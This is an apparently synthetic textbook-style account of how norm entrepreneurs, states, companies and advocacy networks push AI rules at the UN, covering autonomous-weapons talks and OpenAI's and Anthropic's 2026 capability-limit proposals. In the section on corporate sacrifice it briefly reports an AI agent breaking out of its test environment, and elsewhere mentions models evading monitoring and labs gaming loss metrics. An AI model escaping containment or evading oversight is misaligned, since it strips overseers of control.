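# How norm entrepreneurs and elite advocacy networks set the international AI agenda

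## Norms, agendas and influence at the United Nations

An international norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour for states or other international actors. Examples include the norms that armies should not shoot at medics and that women may vote. Many norms began with people outside public office, such as campaigners, academics, retired statesmen and members of expert panels. Since the early 2010s, such people have pressed governments to accept standards for artificial intelligence (AI), at first mainly for weapons that choose their own targets and later for AI in general. Much of that pressure goes through the United Nations. International relations scholars developed terms for describing such efforts in the 1990s, mostly by studying older causes such as women's suffrage and the ban on land mines.

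### Norms and the people who promote them

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Breaking a norm therefore draws disapproval, unlike dropping a habit or a convenient practice, and the state usually feels that it owes others an explanation. Researchers can treat such explanations as evidence of a norm. In the 1990s, the American government kept explaining why it needed land mines in South Korea, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as evidence that a norm against mines was forming. They also kept the existence of a norm separate from what states do, because if obedience were part of the definition, there would be no point in asking whether norms change behaviour.

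A norm entrepreneur is a person, organisation, state or company that works to persuade others to accept a new norm. Finnemore and Sikkink's model case is Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaigned for the treaty that protects the wounded and those who treat them. The ICRC still promotes new norms, and autonomous weapons are now one of its main concerns.

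Norm entrepreneurs usually first try to get their issue onto an agenda, meaning the set of issues that governments and international bodies treat as needing discussion or decision. They then seek uptake, which means that their proposal appears, whole or diluted, in an official document or institution. Uptake is the easiest kind of success to check, because anyone can compare the campaigners' text with the official one. But a match does not prove that the campaign caused it, since a government may have reached the same idea by itself, or both texts may draw on a third. The official version can also be much weaker than the proposal, as when campaigners ask for a treaty and get a working group.

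Finnemore and Sikkink divide a norm's life cycle into three stages. In the first, emergence, entrepreneurs persuade a few governments. In the second, the cascade, other governments follow quickly, less because their own citizens demand it than because they want to conform, to look legitimate and to think well of themselves. In the third, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop arguing about it. A tipping point separates the first two stages, at roughly a third of all states, though scholars dispute both the figure and whether norms follow the stages so neatly. Many norms never reach the tipping point. Those that do have usually entered international rules and organisations first, because a written rule makes clear what counts as a violation and helps governments coordinate their disapproval. Women's suffrage was an exception, but the pattern explains why people with an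 idea about AI spend so much effort on UN documents.

### Five levels of influence

In *Activists Beyond Borders*, also from 1998, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink studied transnational advocacy networks, which are groups in several countries that share values, exchange information and campaign together. Because "influence" is a vague term, they distinguished five things that such a network might influence.

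1. Agenda: whether governments discuss the issue at all.
2. Stated positions: what states and international organisations say they favour.
3. Procedures: how and where states decide, for instance through a new committee, a mandate to negotiate, or a seat for campaigners in the room.
4. Policy: the treaties, laws and rules that states adopt.
5. Behaviour: what states then do.

Each level is harder to reach than the one before, though a campaign need not take them strictly in order. A government can easily say in public that it favours a rule, but once it has, campaigners can hold it to that statement, a tactic that Keck and Sikkink call accountability politics.

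The campaign against land mines went through all five stages. Anti-personnel mines kill and injure civilians as well as soldiers, sometimes decades after a war ends. Until the 1990s governments treated mines as a matter for military lawyers, and a 1980 UN convention on conventional weapons restricted their use without banning them. In 1992 six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and put a ban on the agenda by presenting mines as a humanitarian scandal.

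States then changed their stated positions. In 1994 President Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the world should aim to eliminate anti-personnel mines. By Finnemore and Sikkink's count, 60 states, about a third of the total, supported a ban by May 1997.

The decisive change was in procedure. From 1995 to 1996 the members of the 1980 convention reviewed its rules on mines by consensus, and agreed on tighter restrictions but no ban. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, closed a meeting in Ottawa by inviting governments back in December 1997 to sign a ban treaty that had yet to be negotiated. The new talks were for states that wanted a ban, their rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the campaign had a seat as an observer. At the final round in Oslo the United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not join the treaty when it failed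 to get them.

Government policy changed within months. France and Britain, which both produced mines, came to support a ban in mid-1997. Finnemore and Sikkink write that 124 states "ratified" the Mine Ban Treaty that December, but governments signed it then and ratified it later. It took effect on 1 March 1999, and around 160 states belong to it today.

The record on behaviour is more mixed. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has nearly ended. But the United States, Russia, China and India never joined, and Russia has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. A sceptic could say that the treaty mostly bound states that had little use for mines. Finnemore and Sikkink offer a partial answer with their idea of critical states, those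 without which a norm cannot achieve its purpose. France and Britain were critical, unlike countries that neither made nor used mines, so their signatures are better evidence of influence than most of the other 120 or so.

### How the UN makes its texts

News reports often say that "the UN" has called for something. The phrase can cover texts with very different authors and very different force.

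| Text | Who writes it | Who must agree | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretary-General's report | UN staff, in the Secretary-General's name, often at the Assembly's request | Nobody else | None |
| Advisory body's report | Experts who serve for a limited time | The experts themselves | None |
| General Assembly resolution | Diplomats of the sponsoring states | A majority of the states that vote yes or no | A recommendation to states |
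| Decision under the weapons convention | Diplomats of the member states | Every member, in the sense that none objects | Depends on the text; a protocol binds the states that join it |

António Guterres, Secretary-General since 2017, can speak out whenever he likes but has little power to decide. Johnson's UN News report *From AI to 'killer robots'* traces Guterres's calls for AI controls back to a speech to the Assembly in 2017. In August 2026 Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, renewed a joint appeal for binding rules on autonomous weapons. In ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, they said plainly that the decision lay with the states due to meet in Geneva that November.

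Secretary-General's reports matter mostly because diplomats build later resolutions on them. The General Assembly requests a report, and UN staff collect governments' views and add observations. In its 2025 resolution on AI in the military domain, for example, the Assembly arranged informal exchanges in Geneva where states could discuss the Secretary-General's report. Advisory bodies outside the UN staff also contribute proposals. In 2024, the High-Level Advisory Body on AI proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue, and the UN now has both.

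The UN General Assembly votes on a weapons resolution twice, first in its disarmament committee, the First Committee, where all 193 UN members sit, and some weeks later in the full Assembly. Under the UN Charter, each member has one vote. Most questions need a simple majority and important ones need two-thirds, with abstentions not counted. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* records the committee votes on two texts in November 2025. The one on AI in the military domain passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The one on AI in nuclear command systems, which is closer to the nuclear powers' concerns, passed by only 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly then adopted the military domain resolution by 167 to 5. The United Nations summary lists the five opponents as Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. The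 resolution passed despite their opposition, but it does not oblige them to do anything.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is the 1980 treaty under which the talks on mines stalled. Its 128 member states add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single determined objector can block a text. Even so, in 1995 they agreed on a protocol that bans blinding laser weapons and binds the states that joined it.

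### One proposal in two forums

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have been before both bodies, and the two have treated the subject very differently.

The Geneva track is the older one. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members of the convention held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since. At the convention's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, supporters of binding rules tried to move to a treaty, but Japan, the United States and others blocked them. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the conference ended with no results from eight years of work.

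Two years later the members agreed that the experts would formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). Supporters of a treaty could read "instrument" as a treaty, and opponents could read it as a voluntary code. The group finished on 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus, its chairman told states (United Nations, 2026), but the question of legal form was still open.

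Meanwhile the supporters had gone to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that campaigns for a treaty, reports in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) that the second passed the First Committee by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions. The second resolution also provided for talks in New York open to every state, including the 65 or so that do not belong to the convention. The third, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. It returned the matter to Geneva and, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), asked the convention's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states supported a further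 committee text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and also raised procedural objections. Because the conference decides by consensus, this opposition was enough to block the mandate.

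The members adopted a two-year mandate for the expert group to draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether it is legally binding after the drafting is finished. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called this a "significant step forward", with some justification, since the group's earlier task was only to formulate elements. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". On Keck and Sikkink's scale, the campaign has influenced the agenda, many stated positions and some procedures, but not yet policy at the UN.

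The Assembly's resolution did not commit anyone to a treaty, which is partly why 164 states could vote for it. The vote therefore does not show that 164 states wanted a treaty and only a handful stopped them. The count of 98 is the better measure of support for binding rules, though it includes states that were merely open to the idea. Still, 98 is a majority of the convention's 128 members and a bare majority of the UN's 193. The proposal would probably have had the votes in Geneva under the Assembly's rules, at least if a simple majority were enough.

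Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons could leave the Geneva conference, where they keep losing, and negotiate among willing states, as Canada did on landmines in 1996. The argument against this is that the states most likely to build such weapons, which are the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, would stay away. On the other hand, the mine ban changed a good deal without the United States, Russia or China. In their joint appeal of August 2026, Guterres and Spoljaric still said that the Geneva conference "offers the clearest path available" to binding rules, but the conference later failed to agree on such a path.

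### UN steps on AI, 2017–2026

The lines on the Secretary-General's speech, the scientific panel's warning and the Global Dialogue follow Johnson.

- September 2017: Guterres tells the General Assembly that AI has "spectacular" potential and could disrupt jobs, security and society.
- November 2017: The Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons holds its first session in Geneva.
- November 2021: The member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopt a recommendation on the ethics of AI.
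- October 2023: Guterres appoints the High-Level Advisory Body on AI.
- December 2023: The Assembly adopts its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- March 2024: The Assembly adopts its first resolution on civilian AI, without a vote.
- September 2024: World leaders adopt the Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which call for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- August 2025: The Assembly creates the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.
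- December 2025: The Assembly adopts its third resolution on autonomous weapons, by 164 votes to 6.
- June 2026: The scientific panel warns that AI could "cause catastrophic harm".
- July 2026: The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva; the second is due in New York in May 2027.
- November 2026: The weapons convention's members fail to agree on treaty negotiations and give the expert group two more years.

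## Norm entrepreneurs: the people, states and companies that promote rules for AI

Most entries in that chronology record decisions by governments or UN officials, but the ideas behind them often came from people without the authority to make those decisions. In 1996 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such people "norm entrepreneurs" in his article *Social Norms and Social Roles*. He argued that many customs are weaker than they look because people follow them without much believing in them. When someone speaks out against a custom, it becomes easier for the next person to do so, and the custom can then collapse quickly. Two years later Finnemore and Sikkink applied the idea to relations between states, describing norm entrepreneurs as "agents having strong notions about appropriate or desirable behavior in their community".

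### What makes someone a norm entrepreneur

Norm entrepreneurs begin by describing a problem so that a familiar practice looks wrong. Scholars call this framing. Army commanders in Henry Dunant's day regarded captured doctors and medical supplies as spoils of war, and Dunant and his colleagues had to persuade them to treat medics as neutral. A new norm always competes with an older one, and its promoters sometimes break the older one on purpose, as the suffragettes did when they chained themselves to fences.

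Norm entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform, meaning a body that gives them information, standing and access to governments and the press. Some build one, as Dunant did. Others work within an existing organisation, whose staff and structure affect which norms it will promote. At the World Bank, for example, many economists resisted norms on poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify the benefits. Norm entrepreneurs usually need some governments to take up their cause, and they can rarely force a powerful government to do so.

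Finnemore and Sikkink explain most norm entrepreneurship by three motives. Empathy is the capacity to share another's feelings. Altruism means helping others even at the risk of serious harm to oneself. Ideational commitment is belief in the ideals behind a norm, whether or not the believer gains by it. They add that many norm entrepreneurs act on "a redefined understanding of their interests" and not against those interests, which matters a good deal for AI companies. Suffragists, for example, wanted the vote for themselves, but they first had to persuade most other women to want it too.

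The definition covers people who promote bad norms as well as good ones. Promoters of racial superiority and divine right also thought their standards were appropriate. The political scientist Carmen Wunderlich argued in 2020 that researchers have nevertheless favoured "feel-good" cases.

A lobbyist wants a particular decision, such as a tax exemption or a softer clause in a bill, and may need only a private understanding with one official. Norm entrepreneurs need other people to believe that their standard is right, or at least to behave as if they did. Policy entrepreneurs, whom John Kingdon described in his 1984 study of Washington, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, have a solution ready and wait for a crisis or an election that lets them attach it to a problem. Their solution may involve no judgement about proper conduct. An expert adviser answers a question that an official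 body has asked. One person can do all of these things in the same month, so it is safer to classify acts than people.

### Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, clearly fits the definition of a norm entrepreneur. In April 2015 he acted as an adviser, speaking as an invited expert at the weapons convention's talks in Geneva. The next month he tried to create a norm, arguing in the journal *Nature* that AI researchers, as a profession, should take a position on autonomous weapons, as physicists had on nuclear arms.

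Many critics of autonomous weapons object that a machine should not decide to kill a person, while Russell stressed that the weapons are cheap and scalable. He described them as potential weapons of mass destruction because a small group could launch a million of them if no soldier has to supervise each one. In November 2017 he and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, presented in Geneva the short film *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down students. Russell's argument appeals to generals as well as humanitarians, since even a strong army has reason to fear a weapon that anyone can afford.

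Russell had little to gain financially from a ban on autonomous weapons, but AI researchers had an interest in one because a public backlash against killer robots could damage their field. The 2015 open letter against these weapons, which Russell signed, made that argument.

### China's initiative and its proposed organisation

States can also be norm entrepreneurs, and they have the advantage of a vote in international bodies and a diplomatic service. Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing in October 2023. In it, China calls for AI that serves people and respects national sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries, and talks under the UN on an international institution to govern AI. China also opposes exclusive blocs that hold back other countries' AI.

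China has a clear interest in that last point. The day before Xi's announcement, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese diplomats present such limits as violating a general standard that every country has an equal right to develop AI. This is what Finnemore and Sikkink call framing, and it appeals to governments that fear falling behind. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a Chinese-drafted resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which had more than 140 co-sponsors. The resolution covers the development part of China's programme but not the complaint about exclusive blocs.

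In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang went further and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat. It still had no founding treaty that November, when Xi was asking other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit to support it. The organisation would give China its own platform, and on Finnemore and Sikkink's account, China's priorities as host would influence which norms it promoted.

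### The Rome Call and the Holy See

The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body that works mainly on medical ethics, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. The first signatories included Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and a minister of the Italian government. They endorsed six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in 2023, and representatives of Asian religions signed in Hiroshima in 2024. The Call has no means of enforcement, so the signatures are weak evidence of influence, though critics can cite the text against the companies that signed it.

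The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is unusually well placed to promote rules for AI. It has diplomatic relations with more than 180 states and belongs to the weapons convention, so its diplomats take part in the Geneva talks as members. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI and human intelligence. *Antiqua et nova* describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not another form of it. It calls autonomous weapons a cause for grave ethical concern because machines lack moral judgement.

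Francis's successor, Leo XIV, told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had written the Church's 1891 letter on workers' rights in response to the industrial revolution, and the new pope saw a comparable upheaval under way. In January 2026, in his message for World Communications Day, he warned of chatbots that simulate affection and of the power that a handful of companies hold. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI.

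The Church has little apparent commercial motive and is clearly committed to the ideas it promotes. Like every campaigner, it also has an interest in its own moral authority.

### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

Companies were promoting international norms before the current AI boom. In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" at a security conference in San Francisco. He wanted governments to stop attacking technology companies and civilian infrastructure in peacetime, and to report software flaws to the makers instead of hoarding them. An independent body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would investigate attacks and name the states behind them. Three months later the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that America's National Security Agency had found and kept secret. Smith cited the attack to argue for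 his proposal.

Microsoft stood to gain from the treaty Smith proposed, since attackers often targeted its products and the plan put most of the new duties on governments and few on software makers. Louise Marie Hurel and Luisa Cruz Lobato still treated the company as a norm entrepreneur in *Unpacking Cyber Norms* (2018). No government opened treaty talks, but in November 2018 President Macron launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, a non-binding declaration that about 50 governments supported at the start and that Microsoft helped to promote. If the Paris Call counts as uptake of Smith's plan, it is a much weaker version.

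### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a norm for its own industry in *People must remain in control of the future*. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control, and that every leading company should make the same commitment.

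Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI proposed two principles. The first is that companies should agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's reasoning that an AI vastly beyond human understanding might be beyond human control even if it shared human goals perfectly.

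As a yardstick they suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. It measures how well a model predicts text. Take a text of *n* words or word-pieces, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities that the model gave to each correct piece after reading everything before it. The model's loss is then

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure on 22 November and published the company's own figures.

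A numerical limit is attractive because a norm works better when everyone can recognise a violation. But Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. They suggested that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that this was a fancy way "of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since they did propose a condition for going further, but a limit without a figure does not yet bind anyone.

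Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's own loss curve "in kind" and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons not to rely on loss alone, which the Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) covers in some detail.

- Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
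- Companies could game it. A developer could change its training so that the loss figure looks worse while the model stays as strong, at almost no cost.
- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

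Kaplan would add measures of a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) similarly thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that AI's share of development work and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

The two companies agree on the norm that developers should not pass certain thresholds until they can oversee what they build, but they disagree about how to detect a breach. They also address different audiences. On the same day as OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without people,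 and a managed pace for the most advanced AI. Amodei thinks that nobody should trust big technology companies to regulate themselves, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

Faisal points out that Altman and Brockman did not mention government. By contrast, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* called in 2023 for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems, and at the UN Security Council, Altman asked for shared standards as recently as September 2026. On the day the two texts appeared, according to Faisal, British prime minister Andy Burnham urged other countries to commit to human control of AI.

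### Can a company with a commercial stake be a norm entrepreneur?

The argument that it can has four premises.

1. A norm entrepreneur is an actor that works to persuade others to accept a new standard of conduct. It need not be disinterested.
2. Some AI companies propose standards that would bind themselves as well as their rivals.
3. They accept real costs for the sake of those standards.
4. They try to win others over by persuasion and example, and not only by commercial or political pressure.

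Norm entrepreneurs can have a stake in the norms they promote. Finnemore and Sikkink explain them mainly by empathy, altruism and commitment to ideas, but these motives explain why people promote norms and are not part of the definition. Suffragists gained from the vote, and China would gain from freer trade in chips. Critics can object that, without those motives, every trade association would seem to qualify. Self-interested promoters still differ in what they want. Suffragists wanted the same thing for every woman, whereas a company may want something that is not part of the norm it proposes, such as a slower competitor.

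A rule drafted by a leading company can formally apply to every company and still suit its author best. Terry, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), describes Amodei as asking the government to apply his proposed rules to all the leading companies. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

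Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft bill put the company's existing ideas into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that even a partial draft was a bad sign because it sets the starting point for bargaining. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised a revision.

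Defenders of the companies can fairly say that every general rule binds rivals, so a more useful test is whether a rule would also make its author do something unwelcome. Amodei's five principles would probably meet that test if Congress enacted them, but on Hashim's reading the October draft would not.

Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that in September, after an AI agent broke out of its test environment, the company stopped training and testing its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks. Pachocki accepted that his figures would help competitors, and Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, confirmed the cost.

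Outsiders mostly have to take the companies' word for such sacrifices, and a company whose agent has just escaped has ordinary reasons to stop for a while. Outside evaluators could help, and Anthropic has let some in. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, though it let them publish their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. That is a commercial reason and, for anyone who fears a race, also a safety reason, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

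Amodei calls his account of persuasion the "Race to the Top". He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This pressure works through the labour market, but it can still count as persuasion because the recruits act on their beliefs about proper conduct, and the norm cascades that Finnemore and Sikkink describe are driven partly by the wish for legitimacy and esteem. The evidence is weak because it is Amodei's own recollection.

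A related worry is "ethics washing". Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cite research suggesting that companies commit to non-binding guidelines while circumventing regulation. Even a cynical public commitment, though, gives others something to compare. When Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, he linked to Amodei's first essay on pacing, from September. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked him for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" In a small but well-documented case of one company's conduct changing another's, Kaplan then published Anthropic's curve, citing Pachocki's example as his reason.

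The argument therefore holds, as long as the label "norm entrepreneur" describes acts rather than actors. Altman and Brockman's post and Kaplan's reply were norm entrepreneurship, at a stage when it required little sacrifice. Circulating the draft bill was closer to lobbying.

### What researchers have found

In 2023, there was little research on whether any of this work changes the rules on AI. Tallberg and colleagues found that research on global AI governance was mostly descriptive. On norm entrepreneurship, they could cite only "preliminary findings", from a 2021 study by Inga Ulnicane, that civil society organisations had advocated norms on fundamental rights in EU AI policy and elsewhere. They also reported early signs that the OECD and the EU had given such groups access, and a survey on autonomous weapons suggesting that AI companies and civil society groups have different interests.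 They left open how much either influenced the rules governments adopted. They also thought researchers had neglected networks of programmers, a likely source of norms, whose expertise gives them a say in how people use several AI technologies.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, three members of the same team, later analysed what companies, campaigners and other organisations wrote in the public consultations on the EU's AI law (*AI Regulation in the European Union*, 2024). All types of organisation expressed concern about AI and supported regulation in some form. Businesses worried less about the harms and preferred laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with strong commercial AI sectors. This fits the record of 2026 fairly well, since a company's support for regulation in general is a poor guide to which regulation it will accept. The study measured what organisations asked for, so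 finding out who got it would require comparing the submissions with successive drafts of the law.

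## Advocacy networks and the campaign against autonomous weapons

Campaigners rarely have Microsoft's money or China's diplomats, so they tend to work in groups. Keck and Sikkink call such a group a transnational advocacy network. Besides non-governmental organisations (NGOs), it can include churches, foundations, journalists, academics and sympathetic officials inside governments and the UN, and joining requires no formal agreement. The longest-running network on AI opposes autonomous weapons and has existed in some form since about 2009.

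### Four tactics and the boomerang

Keck and Sikkink described four tactics that advocacy networks use because they cannot outvote or outspend governments. Opponents of autonomous weapons have tried all four.

- Information politics means finding facts and getting them quickly to people who can use them. Stop Killer Robots has a research team, Automated Decision Research, that records where each state stands on a treaty.
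- Symbolic politics means using names, images and events that make a distant problem vivid. "Killer robots" is such a name. When the campaign began in 2013, its members took a friendly-looking robot to Parliament Square in London to hand out leaflets.
- Leverage politics means getting a stronger actor to put pressure on the target, either with something material, such as aid or trade, or by shaming it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, with public support from campaigners, and Google let the contract lapse.
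- Accountability politics, the tactic of holding governments to their own statements, works only after a government has said something useful, which is one reason why campaigners care so much about the wording of resolutions.

Keck and Sikkink also described a "boomerang pattern", in which a group that cannot get a hearing from its own government sends information to allies abroad. The allies then lobby their own governments, or an international organisation, to press the government that refused to listen. After the 1976 coup in Argentina, relatives of people the army had abducted sought help from the courts without success. They gave testimony to Amnesty International and to exiles, the United States cut military aid, and an inter-American human rights commission came to investigate. Disappearances fell sharply within a few years.

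The boomerang pattern fits autonomous weapons only loosely, because the Argentine relatives were victims and no one could yet point to a victim of an autonomous weapon. It does fit in that British and American campaigners found that their governments saw no need for new law and turned to Austria, Brazil and Costa Rica. This did not put much pressure on London and Washington, since Austria gives them no military aid that it could cut.

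Keck and Sikkink expected networks to do best when the issue is bodily harm to vulnerable people and a short chain of cause and effect shows who is to blame. Autonomous weapons would clearly cause bodily harm, but blame is harder to assign, and the academic argument against these weapons began with that difficulty.

### From academic warnings to a campaign

In his 2007 article *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon chose its own targets and committed an act that would be a war crime for a human soldier, the programmer could not have foreseen the choice, the commander would not have made it, and nobody could meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concluded that it would be unethical to use such weapons. One objection is that commanders are already held responsible for shells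 that land in the wrong place. Sparrow replied that this becomes unfair as weapons become more autonomous.

The same year, Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, warned newspaper readers that armies were planning robots that would decide whom to kill. In 2009 he and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin took the opposing side, arguing that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or desire for revenge. The UN General Assembly expressed a similar hope in its 2025 resolution, which recognised that new technologies could "help to better protect civilians in conflict in certain circumstances".

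The academics got little response from governments until Human Rights Watch took up the issue. Scholars call it a gatekeeper, a large organisation that other NGOs tend to follow. In November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity* with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Losing Humanity* argued that fully autonomous weapons could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military gain, as the laws of war require. It also argued that such weapons would lack compassion and leave nobody accountable, and it called for a ban before any state had built one.

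Two days later the Pentagon issued a directive that required commanders and operators to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A directive of that kind takes far longer than two days to write, so American officials had evidently been thinking about the problem independently of Human Rights Watch.

Stop Killer Robots, then called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, launched publicly in London in April 2013. Several of its leaders had campaigned against land mines, including Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for that work. The next month Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, presented a report to the Human Rights Council. He warned that "taking humans out of the loop also risks taking humanity out of the loop". He asked for less than the campaign did, proposing that states suspend the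 testing, production and use of autonomous weapons until they had agreed on rules.

Several governments answered that the subject belonged in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In November 2013 France, which chaired the convention that year, got its members to agree to expert talks in May 2014. The network had put the issue on the agenda of an arms control treaty within a year of *Losing Humanity*, which is very fast. But the move also shifted the discussion from human rights to weapons law, in a forum where every member has a veto.

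### Ten years of talks

The first years of talks in Geneva were friendly and inconclusive. In July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, the Future of Life Institute released the researchers' letter that Stuart Russell had signed. Thousands of people who worked on AI and robotics signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. They predicted that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", meaning cheap and found everywhere. The letter made it harder for diplomats to dismiss the fears as science fiction, though it did not advance the talks by itself.

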